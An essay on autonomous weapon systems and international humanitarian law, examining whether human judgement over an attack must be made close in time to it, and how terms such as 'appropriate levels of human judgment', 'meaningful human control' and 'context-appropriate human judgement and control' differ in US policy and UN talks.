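# Human judgement in the use of force, and whether it must come close in time to an attack

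## Weapons that select their own targets, and the rules on attack

Many governments, lawyers and campaigners hold that a human must judge whether an attack in war is lawful. Some of them add that this judgement is adequate only if the person makes it close in time to the attack. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. A commander who studies an area for a week, launches a weapon into it and is asleep when it strikes has made a judgement about the attack, though perhaps too early.

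Both claims concern international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict. They became a subject of diplomacy because of autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage (apply force to) targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), government experts affirmed in their final report that September that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

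### From activation to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote IHL, describes how such a weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. Once a person activates the weapon, it can select and engage targets without further human action. Its sensors take in data from the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. The weapon compares these data with a target profile, a generalised sensor pattern such as the radar signature or outline of a type of military vehicle, and applies force if they match. The user has decided in advance what kind of thing will trigger the weapon, and roughly where and for how long it can strike, but which particular object it hits, and when, depends on what the weapon encounters.

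A weapon can select its own targets without artificial intelligence. Once a soldier arms an anti-vehicle mine, any load above a set weight on its pressure plate detonates the charge. The mine's target profile is a weight, which a school bus can match as well as a troop carrier. The ICRC therefore treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A 1907 Hague convention already required contact mines at sea to be designed to become harmless once their user lost control of them. In 1997, a large majority of states agreed to ban landmines that a person sets off, though anti-vehicle mines remain lawful.

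Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on US warships, is a more elaborate case. It shoots down missiles that have got through a fleet's outer defences. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then assesses whether it has killed them. The Navy first installed it in 1980. Firing 4,500 rounds a minute, it empties its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds. The current version also engages helicopters, drones and small fast boats. The addition of boats matters because many civilian craft resemble them, whereas almost nothing civilian resembles an anti-ship missile in flight.

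Active protection systems do a similar job for tanks. Lappin reports in *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats* that one of them, Trophy, has been in service on Israel's Merkava Mk 4 tanks since 2011. Four radar antennas around the turret together cover every direction. When the radar detects an incoming anti-tank projectile, the system tracks it and computes where to intercept it. If the projectile threatens the tank, one of two rotating launchers turns and fires a countermeasure. The system also alerts the crew.

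Phalanx and Trophy engage incoming threats, whereas some loitering munitions search for targets. A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area and then destroys itself by diving on a target. The Israeli manufacturer IAI builds the Harpy to find air-defence radars by their emissions. *HARPY* (2025), an IAI sales brochure, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". According to IAI, a crew can launch it with no prior intelligence on the target's location, and the partner company Palladyne AI says missions last up to nine hours. The crew may therefore launch it against radars without knowing whether any are there.

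IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller relative with an added camera and infrared seeker, so a target no longer has to emit anything. IAI advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". It offers the weapon both as fully autonomous and with a person in the loop. When a person picks or approves each target, the weapon no longer fits the definition, so autonomy in this sense describes a way of using a weapon at least as much as the weapon itself. A missile that only steers itself, or that homes in on a target the pilot has already picked, also falls outside the definition.

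Armed forces use autonomous weapons more narrowly than the sales literature suggests. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, with money going into swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a broader range of targets. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones that strike independently have been used in some select instances in conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out.

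Decision-support systems are often discussed alongside autonomous weapons, but they work differently. They are software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who then decides. Such a system may use far more artificial intelligence than a Harpy does, and its errors can kill as many people, but force follows only if someone acts on its recommendation. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the ICRC lists these systems separately from autonomous weapons and warns that people may rely on them too much.

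*Defining Autonomy*, a publication by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when and what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Where software does all of that with no person stepping in, it already meets the definition above, whatever aircraft or gun delivers the explosive. Systems are harder to classify when a person approves every strike but adds very little by doing so.

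### The three rules on attack

The most important rules here are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), a treaty known as Additional Protocol I. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a burst of fire from a defensive gun is as much an attack as a bombing raid.

The principle of distinction, in Article 48 of the Protocol, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies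 by its nature, but a hotel qualifies only while it houses troops or in some similar condition. The status of people can also change. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenceless. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective.

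The proportionality rule, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Bombing a single parked army lorry would break the rule if the attacker expected the blast to kill thirty people in the market beside it. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, assessed by what the attacker could expect at the time, and the law has no formula for weighing one against the other.

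Article 57 sets out the precautions that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. For example, a commander who can hit an arms depot equally well at night, when the factory next door is empty, should not hit it at noon. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in all the circumstances, including military considerations, which gives commanders some latitude and leaves room for legal dispute.

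### Which states the rules bind

As a treaty, the Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and several major military powers have not. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined either. These states still fall under customary international law, which arises from general and consistent practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A customary rule binds every state except one that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

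The core of all three rules is customary law. The ICRC includes them in its study of custom. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) concluded that state practice establishes the proportionality rule for both wars between states and civil wars. France voted against Article 51 at the drafting conference, fearing that its complexity would hamper defence against an invader, but entered no reservation to it on ratifying. The ICRC has a stake in a broad reading of custom, and the US government set out its concerns about the study in a letter published in 2007. But a committee of American lawyers reached much the same view. The ILA American Branch (2016) reported that all states widely apply the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities, as both custom and treaty law, though experts still debate the scope of some definitions.

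The finer points are less settled, and no single authoritative document lists which provisions of the Protocol the United States accepts. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* partly fills that gap. One contested point is the Protocol's rule that, in case of doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or a school is not in military use. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contains any such presumption, but its Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. The manual presents this as the department's view of customary law. In *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2024), a law professor calls the change remarkable. He notes that the manual does not necessarily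 reflect the views of the whole government, but he thinks experts will probably take the statement as the definitive American position, and he urges the government to clarify the point.

Sensor matches are rarely perfect, so somebody has to decide how close a match must be before an autonomous weapon fires. A presumption of civilian status raises that threshold.

### Rules written for people who choose their targets

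The duties in Article 57 presuppose an attacker with a particular target in view, since a person can verify "the objectives to be attacked" only by knowing what they are. The user of an autonomous weapon instead knows a target profile, an area and a period of time. The ICRC concludes that this user must assess, at activation, every strike the weapon could make in that area and period, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The user must therefore judge whether everything that could match the profile would be lawful to strike whenever it matched. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack itself begins at activation or at the strike.

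Whether an early judgement can satisfy the rule of distinction depends largely on how stable the target's status is. An enemy submarine is a military objective by nature, and its signature differs from that of a merchant ship, so an assessment made at activation will probably still hold at the strike. The ICRC contrasts this with utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, because a target profile for those trucks will also match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Distinction is harder still when the targets are people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder a rifle, yet the difference decides whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it wants a treaty to ban the practice.

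Limiting a weapon to targets that are military by nature makes distinction easier, but proportionality is no easier to assess. Suppose a Harpy finds a radar after six hours. The radar is a military objective wherever it stands, but it may stand in an empty field or against the wall of an apartment block, and a crew that launched without knowing its location could not have estimated the harm to the people inside. The military advantage is easier to assess. The ICRC accepts that when several strikes on radars form part of one operation against an air-defence system, the attacker may weigh the advantage of each as part of the whole operation, though this does not help the crew estimate civilian harm.

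The duty to cancel an attack applies when it "becomes apparent" that something is wrong. IAI advertises the Harpy as "fire and forget", and if nobody is watching the weapon, nobody can notice a problem. A weapon can carry a self-deactivation mechanism, but in the ICRC's view this does not by itself discharge the duty, and a user who could feasibly have chosen a weapon that let a person intervene before the strike may have been obliged to do so.

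A long-range missile also lands some time after launch, and a family may have walked into the building in the meantime. The ICRC allows for this by saying that the difficulties do not exist, "or do not exist to the same degree", with weapons whose user picks a specific target, time and place. But the difference in degree is large. Whoever launches a missile at one building can study that building and its neighbours, and can learn when people are likely to be there. The crew of a searching weapon would have to do the same for every place where the weapon might find a match.

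The ICRC wants limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, the number of strikes and the presence of civilians because each limit reduces the range of strikes that the user has to foresee. Duration is only one of these limits. A tank's active protection system could stay switched on all day and raise few problems of distinction, because almost nothing except a projectile flying at the tank can trigger it, although its countermeasures may still endanger people nearby. If a loitering munition with a target profile for utility trucks were active for a day at the edge of a town, its user could hardly know enough at activation to apply any of the three rules.

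## What "human judgement" means, and how it differs from human control

Human judgement here means a person's assessment of whether using force in given circumstances is lawful and right. Anyone who applies the three rules to a particular attack is exercising it. The person must know something about the circumstances and be able to conclude that the attack should not go ahead. A commander who weighs the facts and gets them wrong has still exercised judgement, though badly. An engineer who wrote the weapon's target profile years earlier has not judged the attack, because the engineer decided what sort of object would trigger the weapon but knew nothing about the circumstances of the attack.

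This definition does not specify when the person must make the assessment. The claim that the assessment must come close in time to the attack (the proximity claim) needs its own arguments.

Human control, a human "in the loop" and human responsibility can each exist without human judgement, although officials and campaigners often use "judgement" interchangeably with these terms.

### Control without judgement, and judgement without control

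Human control is a person's ability to determine or change what a weapon does. Someone may have control without ever using it, whereas a judgement exists only once somebody has made it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find two kinds of control in US weapons policy. Control by design comes before any engagement, through testing, training and legal review that make the weapon reliable enough to do what its users expect. "Finger on the button" control is the ability to step in while the weapon is operating.

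Suppose software proposes targets one after another, and nothing fires until an operator presses a key. The operator can refuse any proposal, and so has almost complete control over the use of force, but approves every one without asking whether the vehicle in the picture is military or who is standing next to it. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, describes a similar operator, who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex. In the US view, such an operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". A rule that required only control would permit this arrangement.

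Suppose a commander spends several days studying a stretch of desert. Patrols and aerial photographs show an enemy armoured column, no houses and no civilian traffic. After weighing this evidence, the commander launches a weapon that will search the area for armoured vehicles for two hours and cannot be recalled. The commander has made a careful judgement and had a good deal of control before launch, through the choice of target profile, area and duration, but has none afterwards. If a convoy of refugees drives into the area after half an hour, the commander may see it on a drone feed and realise that the attack has become unlawful, but be unable to intervene.

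The second case shows that control gives people the power to act on a later judgement. The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful therefore depends on both judgement and control, because somebody has to recognise that the facts have changed and somebody has to be able to stop the weapon.

More control does not always mean better judgement. The United States points out in the same paper that automating basic tasks can give an operator more time to understand the wider situation, and that taking control away from people sometimes serves their intentions better. Its example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. But this is an easy case, because hardly any pilot ever wants to hit the ground, so the designers could settle the matter years in advance. Whether to destroy a particular truck depends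 on where the truck is and who is in it.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and phrases such as "in the loop" describe a person's place in that sequence. Firlej and Taeihagh give the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, a machine can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself but a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and delivers force without any human input. The last definition is not quite literally true, since a person always activates the weapon. A Phalanx gun firing under an operator's supervision is an on-the-loop weapon, while a Harpy searching for radars alone is an out-of-the-loop one.

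Only the commander who studied the desert exercised judgement, even though the operator who approves everything is in the loop and the commander is not. Whether someone is in the loop depends on when they can act, and they may act without thinking first.

Terms such as "human on the loop" can mislead even as a guide to control. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine two weapons that both choose their own targets after a person has framed the mission. Nobody can override Weapon A, and a person has only a very short time to override Weapon B. Weapon B counts as having a human on the loop, but if the time is too short for anyone to notice a mistake, there is no practical difference between the two weapons.

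The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, never uses the word "loop", although military officials often describe it as though it did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel who said in 2021 that the policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS calls him "simply wrong", and the directive does let supervised weapons select their own targets when they defend a ship or a base. A defence official repeats the mistake in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 news report, citing the directive for the statement that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The US military approved a revised targeting manual in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which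 carries a Bloomberg report, the manual describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

### Responsibility

Human responsibility concerns who must answer for an attack. It does not require that anybody judged the attack beforehand. A commander who signs strike orders without reading them is responsible for the deaths that follow, and can be blamed for not judging the attack.

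Responsibility can also be spread more widely. The Geneva talks of 2020 and 2021 ended without an agreed report, but Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists points the chair thought could form a basis for consensus. One was that people can exercise responsibility for these weapons in various ways throughout the life cycle, which involves designers and testers as well as users. Judgement about an attack cannot be spread in the same way, because a tester has no particular attack to assess.

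The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kelly introduced in June, conflates human judgement with human control. It opens by proposing requirements for "human judgment in the use of force", but the term it defines is "ultimate human responsibility", which it describes as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. Most of these abilities are forms of control. A well-trained operator who approved every proposal on a screen would have the first two, and the definition does not require the operator to use them. The commander in the desert cannot intervene, and could meet the definition only through its proviso "when appropriate given system design".

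### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense put "judgment" into official policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), this was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, and it came out two days after the organisation's own report calling for a ban on them. Gubrud, writing for a group of scientists and other campaigners who also wanted a ban, thought the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" (*DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2012).

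Under the directive's central sentence, the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A separate paragraph requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, but no paragraph requires a person to assess each engagement.

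Under the directive, senior officials must approve the more novel weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. If the military need is urgent, officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. Under the 2012 text, that waiver could cover everything the reviewers had to check, including whether the design allowed for human judgement, except the legal review. Firlej and Taeihagh concluded that the legal review was in effect the only binding requirement at the design stage.

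The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text on 25 January of that year, keeps the central phrase word for word. It replaces "human operator" with "operator", but this changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person. More usefully, it defines a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A weapon that an operator sends against one tank formation can therefore count as semi-autonomous, while a weapon sent to find any tank of a certain model cannot.

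Neither version defines "appropriate levels". The United States explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. A Phalanx gun hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be more appropriate. The United States also argued that technical progress would soon make any fixed international standard obsolete.

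Critics have said the policy is too flexible. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the recognition of human judgement but said that the new text had missed a chance to clear up the old one's ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint about the missing definition. The US explanation is a good reason not to set one level of judgement for every weapon, but a weaker reason to set no minimum. The department could have required at least one person to assess the lawfulness of every attack, at whatever stage, and still have allowed Phalanx, since a captain can make that assessment when switching the gun on.

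The phrase itself does not mention time, but a neighbouring clause requires a weapon to complete its engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to break off or ask the operator for further input. The 2023 version adds geographic area and other constraints. Because the clause requires only that the weapon follow its user's plan, it permits a nine-hour search if the commander intends one. The United States came closer to the worry behind the proximity claim in 2018, when it said that even an attack on an authorised target could be "unintended" if the facts had changed significantly since the authorisation, for instance because the two sides had negotiated a ceasefire. Its remedy is to hold the weapon to the intended timeframe, which helps only if the commander chose a short one.

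Another 2023 addition to the directive suggests that judgement need not come close in time to an attack. Senior reviewers must now check that the design allows appropriate judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", and planning can finish long before a strike. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a further update of the directive.

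### "Meaningful human control"

The campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" began as a response to a British promise. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". According to British military doctrine, however, only "a small technical step" separated an aircraft that reported targets to a supervisor from one that fired based on its own sensors, and the second would be lawful if it properly assessed the legal principles. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, pointed out this discrepancy. It called on the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

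The group Article 36 set out what human control would require. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why any object has been proposed as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Setting some parameters for a mission is not enough, because somebody would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 (2015) added that control must be "more that [sic] a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

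Most of the difference between "judgement" and "control" disappears here. The United States says that the operator pressing the button has control but lacks judgement, while Article 36 says that the same operator lacks *meaningful* control, so both consider the arrangement inadequate. The word "meaningful" adds judgement and accountability to the campaigners' idea of control. This makes "meaningful control" a demanding standard, but the phrase can also hide which requirement a given weapon fails to meet.

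The phrase also became vaguer as it spread. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so they might mean control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. A government could then claim control over its weapons in general while letting one launch decision lead to many separate strikes.

The United States rejected "control" as the main concept. It said in 2018 that the term "risks obscuring the genuine challenges in human-machine interaction", and preferred to ask whether force carries out what commanders and operators intend. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the American concern was that "control" suggests a tool dependent on constant human input. That would be a fair objection to some uses of the word, but Article 36 did not ask for constant input. It discussed ship-mounted anti-missile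 guns, whose users understand the sensors and limit where and for how long the guns operate, and it wanted the British government to specify which of these limits would be enough.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation, raised a different objection. It recommended that the Geneva talks focus on outcomes, meaning fewer inadvertent engagements, instead of processes such as human control. The objection applies equally to a requirement of human judgement. If a weapon used without human judgement hit fewer civilians than one with a careful operator, CNA's approach would seem to favour the first. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what purpose the judgement serves.

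Of the three phrases, only this one came with an explicit statement that timing matters. Article 36 wrote that human control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that require "specific timely consideration" of the target, the context and the expected effects. It did not say how recent that consideration must be, and the condition covers only attacks that require it. A single strike on the armoured column in the desert might still be under meaningful human control, since the group accepted that one attack can include several target objects, but a weapon that spent a day striking vehicles around a town would not be.

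### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and their drafts use both "judgement" and "control". Before those drafts, the UK government declared weapons unacceptable if they attack without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. "Involvement" is weaker than either judgement or control, because an operator who presses a key by reflex is involved without exercising either.

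The chair's summary of the 2020–2021 talks had referred only to judgement. States were to ensure that an operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context", including through constraints on the weapon and the parameters of its use. The commander in the desert would easily meet this requirement. The longer phrase appeared in the "rolling text", a working draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised from session to session.

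In 2025 states still disagreed about the wording. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, compiled by the disarmament monitoring project Reaching Critical Will, includes a background paper by the chair on the phrase. Eleven European states, among them France and Germany, submitted a paper on the "human element", a title that uses neither "judgement" nor "control". The United States, the United Kingdom and nine others submitted draft articles based on existing IHL. Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) reports that delegations were still debating what the phrase meant at the September session.

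The United States had argued for "judgement" alone, on the grounds that a person can control a weapon completely without thinking, and that automation can take control away and still carry out human intentions. Those who preferred "control" could answer that a commander's judgement protects nobody once the facts change, unless someone can act on the change. Both objections identify real weaknesses, which is a reason to keep both words. But joining them with "and" does not settle whether a weapon that nobody can recall is under enough control if its user judged carefully at launch. "Context-appropriate" allows a state to answer yes for an empty desert and no for a town, or yes for both.

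At the end of the session, 42 states, including Brazil, France, Germany and Pakistan, declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The United States and the United Kingdom did not join them.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the chair moved the phrase from the part of the draft on obligations that IHL already imposes to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters legally because the phrase would previously have read as a description of what the law already demands of every state, and it now reads more like an additional rule. A few observers asked for stronger wording, so that people would always retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and engaging targets. This would be much harder to satisfy than judgement over the "operational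 context", and a weapon that chose its own targets in the desert would probably fail.

The experts' final report in September 2026 kept both "judgement" and "control". The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" does not specify when the judgement must be made. Someone who thinks it must come close in time to an attack can argue that only a late judgement is appropriate in a crowded or changing place. An opponent can argue that a commander who sets tight enough limits in advance has already made an appropriate judgement.

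## The argument that only people can comply with the law of war

People who hold that only humans can comply with IHL usually rely on two arguments, and often do not distinguish them. The argument from duty is that IHL places duties on states, armed groups and individuals, not on weapons, and nothing can comply with a duty it does not have. The argument from ability is that the rules require evaluation in context, and machines cannot evaluate.

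The argument from duty would stand however good weapons became, because even a weapon that never made a mistake would have no legal obligations. The argument from ability has practical force, but a good enough machine would refute it. Treated as one argument, they look like a permanent objection with practical force, but neither has both qualities.

### What follows from whom the law binds

Hardly anyone disputes the premises of the argument from duty. The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so applying IHL depends on what human beings decide and do, and that the decision to launch a weapon is always a human one. Heller, a law professor who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, agrees in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that these weapons decide nothing and carry out targeting rules that people gave them. *Bombs, Bots, and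 the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which also defends autonomous weapons, goes further. It argues that a weapon cannot attack, because an attack is an act of violence and a weapon cannot act, so any breach of the law must trace back to a combatant's choice.

Both sides agree that the law of war binds people, but this shows only that people keep their legal duties when they use autonomous weapons. A commander who launches a Harpy owes the people living next to the radar the same duties as one who shells it. The defenders infer that an autonomous weapon is legally like an artillery shell, which has no legal duties of its own, while the critics infer that a person must do the assessing. The shared premise doesn't settle whether the commander must make each assessment personally, because people often use tools to carry out their duties. For example, an instrument that identifies a radar's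 emissions may be the best feasible way to verify a target.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A pilot flies out in bad weather to bomb an enemy position. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, and the details are in the aircraft's computer. The pilot cannot see the target properly and relies on the briefing, the computer's suggestion of when to release the bomb, and the bomb's guidance. The pilot never gathers intelligence or analyses the law. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who assessed the attack. But the targeting cell and its lawyer did assess it, so the example does not settle whether people could have left the assessment to software.

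The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that determining whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It also holds that a person must judge whether the technical processes are good enough for the particular attack. In effect, it treats the decision on lawfulness like a verdict, which a juror may not leave to software however accurate the software is, rather than like a tax return, which must be correct but for which software may do all the sums.

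The ICRC bases this argument partly on the wording of the Protocol, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and partly on what states have said. The GGE affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with IHL. Seventy states said in 2022 that people must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller quote a firmer statement from 2021, in which seven states including Austria, Brazil and Mexico said that compliance requires "context-specific, value-based judgment by human beings" and that machines cannot substitute for it.

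None of this quite establishes the conclusion. The Protocol's phrase identifies who owes the duty but does not limit the tools they may use. A person could satisfy the GGE's 2019 sentence by judging the whole use of a weapon before activating it. The seven states did express the view that the ICRC's argument needs, but their statement does not bind other states.

The ICRC's principle is also narrower than it may seem, because it lets a person draw the legal conclusion about a whole class of targets at once. A naval commander may conclude that every submarine with a certain sonar signature in a certain stretch of sea is a military objective, and launch a weapon that only looks for submarines in that class. The principle would rule out launching a drone to search a city for hotels and leaving it to work out which ones house enemy troops, because then the software would draw the legal conclusion.

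Some cases fall in between, such as when a commander writes a target profile for "a hotel with three army lorries outside and uniformed people going in". A person has fixed the criteria in advance, but an army convoy evacuating the guests would match them. The ICRC says nobody may classify objects in advance like this, except to some extent objects that are military by nature. That seems right for hotels. It also shows that the ban on delegation matters mainly where the relevant facts are too varied to list beforehand, and there the ban relies partly on the argument from ability. It also relies on the claim that somebody must answer for the conclusion, which is a separate argument about responsibility.

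### Winter's division of the task

The best-known legal version of the argument from ability is Winter (2020), *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*. Winter holds that to apply the rule of distinction, an attacker must be able to observe what is there, recognise what kind of thing it is, and exercise judgement based on awareness of the situation. Winter presents evidence that machines may already be better than people at observing and recognising, but that their capacity for judgement is much more limited. Winter concludes that, given the technology of 2020, using autonomous weapons would be incompatible with distinction and therefore unlawful.

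The conclusion is too broad if it is applied to every weapon that fits the ICRC's definition. Phalanx needs no judgement to tell a missile from a civilian. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes the general point that the rule governs attacks, not weapons as such. A weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a fighter may still be lawful on the open sea. Winter's argument is strongest for places where the weapon itself would have to exercise judgement.

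The argument also depends on what AI could do when it was made. Newcastle Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2023) reports that Winter told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that AI could recognise images but lacked the advanced reasoning needed to tell combatants from non-combatants or to assess acceptable collateral damage. AI models have since become much better at reasoning about a situation that someone describes to them. This doesn't show that a small munition could do the same from a moving camera while an enemy tries to fool it, but we can no longer safely assume that machines cannot reason. It makes more sense to ask what each particular assessment requires.

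### Recognising surrender

Article 41 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) argues that the signs of surrender vary between countries and between kinds of military unit, and that recognising surrender therefore means recognising an intention.

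Heller answers that the rule protects people based on what they express, whatever they privately intend. A soldier who has given up inwardly but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target, while one with raised hands is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol gives the usual signs of surrender. Soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, or stop firing, wave a white flag and come out of shelter. Aircraft waggle their wings, and ships lower their flags. Heller concludes that a machine would need to recognise only a limited number of behaviours, much as it would recognise a uniform. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* says that some weapons already recognise such gestures.

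Heller is right that recognising surrender does not require reading minds. But whether a movement expresses surrender depends on its context, and the signs of surrender are less settled than his argument requires. According to the ICRC, states disagree even about the white flag. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy line in search of a medic. A machine might learn to make these distinctions, but that is considerably harder than detecting raised hands, and the law requires it to get the unusual cases right too.

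Sparrow adds that a machine would have to tell fake surrenders from real ones. This objection is weaker, because soldiers also have trouble doing so. Heller observes that fake surrenders would have died out long ago if people could reliably detect them. He thinks a weapon with no instinct for self-preservation could take the risk of waiting longer before firing. That is true if its makers choose to design it that way.

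The wounded raise a different problem. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. Infantry clearing a trench may be able to see that an enemy is helpless, while a pilot strafing the same trench cannot, and the law does not expect the pilot to. On this reasoning, the law would demand less when a weapon has poor sensors. But the user chose the weapon, and may have had a duty to choose one with better sensors. The ICRC warns that sending large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness may breach the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Weapons that hunt for individuals could be expected to find people wounded in earlier strikes and strike them again.

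### Deciding whether a civilian is taking part

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Heller quotes, argues that where fighters wear no uniform, knowing whom to shoot depends on understanding other people's intentions. Heller replies that, under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as taking a direct part in hostilities because of its objective purpose, not the person's state of mind. Firing at soldiers, marking targets for an attack and carrying ammunition to the front line all count.

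However, a purpose can be objective without being visible. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A civilian who steals them for the enemy is taking part in the war and may be attacked, but one who steals them to sell for personal gain is not taking part and may not be attacked. The two thefts would look the same on camera. A sentry might not be able to tell them apart by sight either, but could challenge the thief, or might know that weapons from the base have been turning up on the black market.

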